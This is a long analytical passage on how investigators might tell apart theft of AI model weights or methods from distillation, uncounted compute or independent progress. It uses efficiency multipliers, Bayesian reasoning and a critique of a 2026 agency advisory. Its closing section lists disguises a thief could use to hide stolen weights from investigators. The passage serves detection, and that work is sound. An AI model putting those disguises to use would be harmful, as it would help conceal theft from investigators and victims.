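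Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, but equal gains on a broad measure can still require unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A rival that went from 3 minutes to 30 would appear to leap ahead while gaining very little ability.

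### How large a gain is too large

AI assistance has raised the pace that an honest developer can sustain. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Methods previously improved 3-fold a year, so this speedup would mean a 16- to 27-fold improvement a year (3^2.5 to 3^3), or about 4- to 5-fold in six months.

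Speeding up methods this much takes a far larger increase in research labour, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, close to the 12 times that staff informally report. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came instead from large-scale reinforcement learning, which brought gains there later than at OpenAI. Under either explanation an honest developer doubled its pace, so the disagreement matters little for judging a rival. The pace could rise further. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

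These figures give a rough threshold for judging a rise in a rival's efficiency multiplier between two models released six months apart and both scored on a broad index.

- **Up to about 5 times.** AI-assisted research at Anthropic's pace would be enough, so the gain is hardly evidence of theft.
- **From 5 to about 20 times.** The rival probably needed a large innovation, comparable to reasoning training. If it adopted one that was already public, or describes one that others can reproduce, independent work remains a good explanation.
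- **Above about 100 times.** The rival would have needed an innovation of that size on top of the fastest AI-assisted progress (20 × 5), all within six months. Independent work is then a poor explanation.

For gains between 20 and 100 times, the judgment depends mostly on whether anyone can identify the innovation. A 100-fold gain adds 0.77 units of capability at unchanged compute, as much as frontier models normally gain in 17 months with growing compute. The threshold also depends on the time between models. Over a full year, the same calculation gives a threshold of 320 to 540 times.

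The threefold gain from stolen methods in the earlier example is far below any of these levels. A thief that stole weights and did almost no training would have an apparent multiplier of 1,000 and exceed the bar, but one that used a tenth of the victim's training compute would not. Without AI assistance, at the old rate of threefold a year, the six-month bar would be about 35 times instead of 100. A rival with few chips for experiments gains less from AI researchers, so the lower bar may still be right for it.

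## Distillation and uncounted compute as rival explanations

A rival's model can look too good for its compute even if the rival stole no weights or methods. The rival may have trained it on another model's answers, benefiting from compute that someone else paid for. The rival may also have used more chips than outsiders counted, or outsiders may have overestimated the compute behind the model they compare it with. Each of these can easily create an apparent efficiency gain of about 3 times, as large as the gain in the earlier example of stolen methods. Together they can create an apparent gain of almost 30 times.

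### Borrowing compute through another model's answers

Epoch AI notes that distillation originally meant training a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's full probabilities for every possible output. A company that distils a competitor's model usually sees only text, so it uses the teacher's answers as training data. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes four uses for a teacher:

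- writing new training examples;
- supplying step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate;
- removing errors and duplicates from existing data;
- grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Distillation can save a lot of compute on hard problems. Suppose a student with 50 billion active parameters solves a problem once in 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. It has to generate a million tokens to find one correct solution, which takes 10¹⁷ FLOP (2 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁶). Learning from the solution takes only another 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If a teacher succeeds in half its attempts at the same length, the developer can buy a correct solution for 20,000 tokens, or 20 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million. The developer's own compute for that problem then falls by a factor of about 34. The teacher's developer used perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP to make it this good, and none of that is counted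 in the student's compute.

A distiller still has to pretrain a model or start from someone else's, so its compute budget should contain an ordinary pretraining run followed by post-training gains that took surprisingly little compute. If it uses the bought text only in post-training, its base model's pretraining loss should be normal for its compute. Reinforcement learning without distillation can produce the same combination. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

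Timing is another clue, because a distiller can gain only after it has access to the teacher. The gains could follow quickly. CNAS recounts that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its distillation traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The student should seldom overtake the teacher in the skills it copied, and Epoch AI treats distillation mainly as a way to catch up. But a developer can train later models on the same teacher outputs, so the gain may persist from one model to the next, as it would with stolen methods.

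The student should also be strongest in the skills its developer sampled from the teacher. Chinese models do come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that this fits distillation, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but fits equally well with companies prioritizing economically useful skills, so the pattern does little to distinguish the two explanations. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS expects would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier.

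A company can also distil a model indirectly, without querying it. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model on an American model's outputs and published it, other companies can train on the published model's answers. The American developer would then find no suspicious accounts belonging to those companies, although their models might still carry behavioural traces of the American model.

### How much distillation saves

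The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs show roughly how much compute distillation can save. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Training the 32-billion-parameter version on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. The smaller figure excludes the compute that Alibaba had already used to pretrain the model.

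Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (mostly easier mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same, smaller | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Same, smaller | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
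| Same, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. If an outsider calculates the efficiency multiplier m from a single benchmark, the result therefore depends heavily on which benchmark they choose. If a rival's m is enormous on a few benchmarks and ordinary on the rest, distillation or narrow training is a better explanation than a general improvement in methods.

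Evidence on broader capabilities points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

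Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, which is probably too little to make up for a tenfold shortage. By the logarithmic rule used earlier, savings of 3 to 6 times add 0.18 to 0.30 units of capability, about as much as a useful theft of methods would. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. It also expects that a developer would still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings.

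Companies may already have far more text than the R1 experiment needed. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese companies, which the researcher Nathan Lambert converts to 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS says were used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, not "orders of magnitude" more, as CNAS writes. Assuming an equal split is also misleading, because MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together had about 3.55 million, or roughly 30 to 90 billion tokens by Lambert's conversion.

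### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used grey-market resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and saved money by sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

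The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development and bases this claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Heavy use shows that the companies thought the data was worth having, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list source models and targeted skills, without token counts, account records or examples of matching outputs. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot assess it.

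The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying the data would add little to that figure. At the assumed $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000 and 100 billion would cost $1 million. The compute that American companies had spent on the teacher models matters more for an estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency.

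The dates are a bigger problem. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which is based on V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. 机器之心 dates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the twelve, to February 2025, after both of those releases, and most of the others are newer still.

| Source models on the list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used them |
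|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | First V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 series, autumn 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

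The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. The last two rows of the table fall outside the period the agencies give, so either the period or the list is wrong.

The allegation could be true of later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, but most of it cannot apply to the models that surprised the world in early 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" existed when DeepSeek trained those earlier models. None of the three had reasoning training, so they could not have supplied the long chains of reasoning that distinguished R1. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model of the time.

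The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the dates better. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, at most about three months before the advisory. That is enough time for post-training but hardly enough to pretrain a large model on the new data.

Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The advisory accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but objects to how the companies gained access and what they used it for. The distinction doesn't affect estimates of m, because licensed and unlicensed text would save the student the same compute. Some Chinese researchers have been more critical. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and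 takes this as a sign that they depend on distillation.

Five months before the advisory, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, gave a more cautious assessment in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She said that public information does not show how much it helps. She considered several other factors, some legitimate and some not, at least as important, and called Chinese engineers innovative. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

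Toner also mentions a theft whose effects investigators could mistake for distillation. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. A developer that trained on such data could make concentrated gains in post-training with little compute and without querying an American model.

### Chips that outsiders do not count

An outsider who misses some of a rival's chips underestimates its training compute C and overestimates m by the same factor:

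apparent m = true m × (true C / counted C)

Suppose outsiders know the rival has 10,000 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, these chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The rival releases a model that matches one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, so outsiders calculate m ≈ 2.9. The true value depends on how many chips they missed.

| Chips outsiders missed | True training compute | True multiplier |
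|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 |
| 20,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.0 |

In the last row, the developer is no more efficient than the one it matched, but its efficiency appears to have risen as much as it did with stolen methods earlier. CNAS and Epoch AI name smuggling and renting as ways for Chinese companies to get more chips, and China also makes its own. Rented chips are particularly easy to miss because a count by owner assigns them to a cloud company, which may be in another country.

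Hidden chips become a less likely explanation as the number needed grows. For an m of 12, this rival would need 110,000 hidden H100s, which would cost about $400 million to $800 million to rent for 100 days at the earlier prices. A company with 1,000 known chips would need only 11,000 hidden ones for the same m. Investigators should therefore ask how many hidden chips would account for m and whether the company could have obtained and powered them.

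If the rival publishes its model's weights, outsiders can estimate pretraining compute without counting chips. They can work out how many parameters are active for each token, then multiply that number by six and by the number of training tokens. But they usually have to rely on the developer for the token count, so a developer could hide two-thirds of its pretraining compute by reporting only a third of its training tokens.

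Hidden chips can distort outsiders' estimates even if the developer never uses them for the final run. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on the final run and 9 on experiments, but 6 of those 9 run on chips nobody knows about. Outsiders see a total of 4 units and calculate that the final run took 25 percent of it, when the true share is 10 percent. The company seems to have found good methods with a third of the usual experiments, as a company that stole them might. Its m is real, since outsiders counted the final run correctly and missed only the hidden experiments.

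### A reference model that used less compute than outsiders thought

Outsiders can also misjudge how much compute was used by the developer a rival is compared with. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, below what outsiders had assumed, and Kaplan writes that these include some that advanced the frontier. Many of the models took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training.

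Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

Anthropic had already corrected an outsider in 2025, when it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces. If training cost $30 million, it used between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and speeds.

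The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the work of about 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN, he considers what would follow if the true FLOP count was a quarter of that, and now guesses about 25,000 H100s. The chip estimate falls only by half because the old guess assumed 8-bit arithmetic and the new one assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower, so the correction affects a comparison of chips less than a comparison of FLOP.

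Suppose a rival's model matches one of these Opus models, and outsiders estimate that it took 10²⁵ FLOP. If we use Nesov's old figure for Anthropic, the rival seems 30 times as efficient. The next table corrects this comparison one step at a time, first replacing Nesov's figure with Anthropic's upper limit, then assuming that the rival used three times as many chips as outsiders counted and that distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of 3.

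| Correction | Anthropic's training compute | Rival's training compute | Rival's efficiency relative to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 30 times |
| Anthropic's disclosure | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 times |
| Uncounted chips | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 times |
| Distillation | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, worth 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 times |

Hidden chips and distillation are assumptions here, and an investigator would need evidence for both. The first correction rests on Anthropic's statement. Since 10²⁶ FLOP is an upper limit, the correction could be larger. If the Opus model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rival's apparent advantage would fall to a factor of 5 before any other adjustment.

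The correction does not apply to every American model. Anthropic's claim covers only most of its models, and Nesov thinks that its larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates for other companies may also be more accurate. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, though Anthropic cannot see their figures. The multiplier for a rival that matches Fable 5 or one of OpenAI's models therefore cannot simply be divided by 3.

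Measured against an open recipe whose compute is known, such as the Llama models that Ho and colleagues used, the rival's m is also unchanged, while Anthropic's is at least three times as high as Nesov's old figure implied. This removes an argument against theft of methods. Stolen methods cannot make a thief more efficient than its victim, so a rival 30 times as efficient as Anthropic would have needed something else. A rival about as efficient as Anthropic could have reached that efficiency with Anthropic's methods or its own.

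## Which cause fits which pattern of capability and compute

An investigator who suspects a rival of theft can see its models, some of its chips and perhaps signs of a break-in. Several causes could explain each observation, so the investigator has to ask which cause makes it much more likely than the others do. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses.

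The analyst draws a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst first works along each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation, then works down the columns to see which explanations the evidence contradicts. Most people instead start from the explanation they favour and collect whatever supports it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The analyst should delete any evidence that fits every explanation equally well.

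The table below applies the method to seven patterns. "Expected" means the cause would usually produce the pattern, "possible" that it sometimes would, and "unlikely" that it seldom would.

| Pattern | Weight theft | Method theft | Independent work | Distillation | Uncounted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump with no training run | Expected, if the thief shows the model | Unlikely, except for post-training methods | Unlikely | Possible, mainly in the copied skills | Expected, if outsiders missed the run |
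| A jump one training cycle after a suspected breach | Possible, but often sooner | Expected | Possible by coincidence | Possible by coincidence | Possible by coincidence |
| Steadily better efficiency on flat compute | Unlikely | Possible, if the thief has lasting access | Expected | Possible, with a better teacher each time | Possible, if the hidden share keeps growing |
| Gains that track new training chips | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible, but gains may come before visible chips |
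| Purchases suited to serving, not training | Expected, if the thief has many users | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, if the training chips are the hidden ones |
| A large new cluster with no gain | Possible, if the thief uses the model in secret | Unlikely after the first full run | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| A constant capability lag | Unlikely | Possible, if the thief has lasting access | Expected | Expected | Possible |

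### Sudden jumps

Of the two kinds of theft, only weight theft lets a developer skip pretraining, so a jump in capability with no training run is strong evidence of it. The main difficulty is knowing that there was no run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that as algorithms improve, monitors have to watch more of the world's compute to catch every run that reaches a given capability. At the threefold annual gain it cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. On the earlier assumptions, the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run then falls from about 29,000 to about 3,200. An investigator who looked only for giant clusters would miss the smaller run and see a jump with no apparent training run behind it.

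A rival that stole methods should show a jump in capability one training cycle after the breach, or about six months in the earlier example. An investigator might therefore look for a jump between the start of the fifth month and the end of the eighth. If an honest developer's progress speeds up abruptly once every four years, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did, the chance that it does so in any four-month window is 1 in 12. If half of all method thefts caused a visible jump in that window, a jump would be six times as likely after a theft as without one, for a likelihood ratio of 6.

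This ratio holds only if the investigator fixed the date of the breach before looking at the rival's models. Large companies have many security incidents, so someone who starts from a jump in capability and searches backwards for a breach will often find one. With six suspected breaches, each with a separate window, the chance that a jump unrelated to theft falls into at least one window is about 41 percent.

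### Gradual gains

Independent research usually makes a developer more efficient even if its compute stays flat. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of this progress into one of 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of 2.5. The figure mainly describes the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, but it is close to the older threefold estimate for training. A spy with permanent access to a competitor's research could produce the same steady gains.

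A steeper slope doesn't distinguish the two either, because honest developers also progressed faster with reasoning models. Scores on the Epoch AI index rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

A single model can also improve quickly with no change in its listed compute. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.4 in April 2025, and a new version scored 145.3 in July. Epoch AI lists both at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 5.9-point rise is roughly 0.25 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. At their average slope, that corresponds to a fourfold rise in the multiplier m in three months. Better reinforcement learning, a good teacher model, stolen post-training methods or post-training compute missing from the estimate could each explain the improvement.

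Almost every developer would show capability gains after buying training chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of frontier models' performance to the scale of training compute. Such gains therefore don't help distinguish method theft from honest work, but they are evidence against weight theft, because a thief with a finished model doesn't need new training chips to improve. If the pattern has a probability of 0.2 under weight theft and 0.8 otherwise, observing it lowers the probability of weight theft from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

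### Chips without a matching gain

Chips with a lot of fast memory but modest arithmetic speed suit inference better than training. A developer that buys many of them and few training chips might be running a stolen model, or it might have many customers. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese companies may be competing to offer cheap models more than the most capable ones, and notes that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, are Chinese. Export controls can also limit which chips a company can buy. One copy of the stolen model in the earlier example needs only 32 H100s, too few to notice among normal purchases. Buying mostly inference chips is stronger evidence of theft if the developer has few known users, no sign of a training cluster and a model near the frontier.

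A large new cluster that brings no gain in capability suggests, if anything, that the developer did not steal useful methods, because those should make each training run more productive. But an investigator has to wait for a run to finish before drawing that conclusion. The developer may also be using the chips for experiments or to serve customers, or its run may have failed. Outsiders sometimes count chips that a company has announced but not yet installed, which leads them to underestimate its methods.

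Honest developers can also use a lot of compute without getting a more capable model. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 thus used 7.6 times as much compute but scored 147.4, slightly less than GPT-5's 150. A thief that used a stolen model only in secret would also have busy chips and unremarkable public models, so this pattern does not rule out weight theft.

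### A constant lag

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months on the Epoch AI index, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. A thief with lasting access to American methods could stay about that far behind, and so could a company that distils each new American model. Epoch AI prefers a simpler explanation, that a steady gap in compute has produced a steady gap in capability.

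This explanation roughly fits the numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. A rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the training compute would then be about ten months behind (ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years). A seven-month lag corresponds to a fivefold gap, so the remaining factor of 2 could come from distillation, uncounted chips, better methods or a compute gap smaller than tenfold. Each is plausible enough that a lag of this length is almost no evidence for or against theft.

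A single theft of weights would not explain a constant lag well, because it produces a jump in capability and then a plateau. But any developer's lag grows between releases and shrinks with each new model, so investigators should compare lags only at release dates.

The lag may not be constant. Open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between China and the US fell to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Four months later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. These figures measure different things, and an investigator who chose among them could find a narrowing, steady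 or widening gap.

### How the multiplier changes from model to model

The causes are easier to tell apart across several models than from one. Suppose a rival releases a model every six months, and its own research triples its efficiency each year. The victim is always three times as efficient as the rival would be without theft. The theft happens just after the rival releases its second model, so the third is the first to benefit. If the rival stole weights, the third model is the stolen one, and the rival has spent only a thousandth as much compute on it as the victim spent training it.

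| Cause | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent work only | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Weight theft | 1 | 1.7 | 9,000 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Method theft | 1 | 1.7 | 9 | 16 | 27 |

Weight theft produces a spike, method theft a lasting step, and independent work a slope. If outsiders know the thief's training compute, the spike is unmistakable, but the step is much harder to identify. Between the second and third models, the method thief's m rises 5.2-fold in six months, hardly more than AI-assisted research at Anthropic's pace might achieve. Distillation that saves two-thirds of the compute would give exactly the same row of numbers, and so would hidden chips that tripled the rival's true compute from the third model on.

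Later models can help separate these causes. If the step came from distillation, it should shrink once the teacher's owner cuts off access, though the rival can keep using the text it already has. If it came from hidden chips, it should disappear when compute is estimated from the model's parameters and training tokens, provided the rival reported the token count honestly. Neither check distinguishes stolen methods from the rival's own good idea.

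Real multipliers are also far noisier than those in the table. Mertens and colleagues fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. Some developers were estimated to be up to 61 times as efficient as others, so a high m alone is poor evidence of theft. Even after they controlled for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

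If this scatter follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 1.45 (ln 41 / 2.56), and the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 2.05. The table below gives the chance that the later of two models from one developer would look more efficient by a given factor even if the developer's methods had not changed.

| Apparent rise in m | Chance without any change in methods |
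|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 37% |
| 3 times or more | 30% |
| 100 times or more | 1.2% |
| 1,000 times or more | 0.04% |

An investigator could therefore detect a spike despite this much noise, but not a step. They would need about 14 models from before the theft and 14 from after it for a threefold step to exceed two standard deviations. This probably overstates the difficulty for flagship models, because the sample mixes models of very different sizes and purposes, includes no reasoning models and uses some rough compute estimates. There should be less scatter when an investigator compares successive flagships on a broad index.

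### From a pattern to a probability

The analyst can put a number in each cell instead of a word. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests asking how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the prior probabilities, meaning how plausible each cause was beforehand:

probability of a cause = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all causes)

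If the evidence is equally likely under every cause, the likelihood cancels out and the priors don't change.

Take two patterns and three possible causes, with "neither" covering independent work, distillation and uncounted compute. All the priors and likelihoods here are invented.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a jump with no visible run | Probability after seeing it | Likelihood of doubled efficiency on unchanged compute | Probability after seeing it |
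|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Method theft | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

For the jump, the three products are 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0039, and weight theft makes up 63 percent of their sum. For doubled efficiency, they are 0.001, 0.1 and 0.234, and method theft makes up 30 percent. The investigator initially thought method theft ten times as likely as weight theft, but is much more confident of weight theft after seeing a jump than of method theft after seeing doubled efficiency.

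A capability jump with no visible training run is stronger evidence of theft than doubled efficiency is, because it occurs much less often without theft. Such a jump is 100 times as likely under weight theft as without theft (0.5 / 0.005). Doubled efficiency is only 1.7 times as likely under method theft as without theft (0.5 / 0.3), because honest developers often double their efficiency too. Given the scatter that Mertens and colleagues found, doubled efficiency would appear in 37 percent of comparisons if nothing had changed and in 58 percent if stolen methods had tripled the true efficiency, a ratio of 1.6. Doubled efficiency is also worth only about two and a half months of frontier progress.

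The first result depends heavily on how often outsiders miss a training run. The likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.005 could come from a 10 percent chance of a jump under method theft and a 5 percent chance under "neither", each multiplied by a 10 percent chance that outsiders miss the run behind it. Changing only the last figure gives these results:

| Share of training runs that outsiders miss | Probability of weight theft after a jump with no visible run |
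|---|---|
| 2% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.14 |

If outsiders cannot see training runs, the apparent absence of one is not evidence of weight theft, and the jump in capability alone raises the probability of theft from 0.02 to 0.14. Better monitoring of compute would therefore do more than better benchmarks to settle a suspicion of weight theft. The probability also depends on whether a thief would show the model. If only one weight thief in five would, as in an earlier example, the likelihood of 0.5 falls to 0.2 and the probability of weight theft falls from 0.63 to 0.40.

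The most useful information about method theft comes from outside the compute record. Suppose the victim finds evidence of a break-in that raises the prior for method theft from 0.20 to 0.60 and lowers "neither" to 0.38. Observing that the rival's efficiency has doubled then raises the probability of method theft to 0.72, a gain of only 12 percentage points compared with 40 from the break-in. Seeing the same higher efficiency in the rival's next model would add little more, because the benefits of a good idea of its own, a stock of distilled data or a hidden cluster would also carry over to that model.

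Heuer's original method gives no guidance on priors. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of them trained in the method. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the population shares, while 13 of the 25 without the training did. The trained analysts were no better at picking the most likely tribe.

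Ignoring priors would be a serious mistake. With equal priors, the same likelihoods give a 0.97 probability of weight theft after a capability jump with no visible training run, and a 0.59 probability of method theft after a doubling of efficiency. Method theft would then look more likely than not, without any new evidence, when it is probably not the cause.

### Both thefts at once

If a thief took both the weights and the methods, the multipliers in the earlier table would run 1, 1.7, 9,000, 16 and 27, a spike followed by a step. With stolen weights alone, m would fall back to 5.2 for the fourth model, so an investigator who saw 16 instead could infer that the thief had probably taken methods as well.

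That inference is weaker if the stolen model is good at AI research, because it could have helped raise the fourth model's efficiency without any stolen documents. The rival's engineers may also have learned from studying the stolen weights. All three explanations start with weight theft, so the uncertainty is about how much the thief took. Heuer recommends that analysts write down in advance which future events would change their minds. An investigator could record the multiplier each explanation predicts for the next model before the rival releases it.

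### Disguises and their cost in compute

A thief that knows what investigators look for can try to produce a different pattern. The table below shows what several disguises would require of a thief that has stolen a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The thief normally trains its own models with 10²⁵ FLOP, at a third of the victim's efficiency.

| Disguise | What it hides | Cost in compute |
|---|---|---|
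| An invented training report | The missing run | None, but the thief needs enough chips to make the report believable |
| A full staged training run | The missing run, even from someone who can watch the chips | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days |
| Further training of the stolen model | Most of the spike | 10²⁵ FLOP brings the multiplier down to 10 times the victim's |
| A release delayed by a year | The jump | None directly, but three-quarters of the saving in training compute disappears |
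| A weakened public version | The jump | None; it may even save inference compute |

An invented report of a training run works best for a company that already has a large cluster. If outsiders can see whether the chips are busy, the thief has to keep them running, but it can use them for useful work such as experiments or serving customers. The thief would have to carry out a real training run only if an observer could distinguish training from other work or demanded records made during the run.

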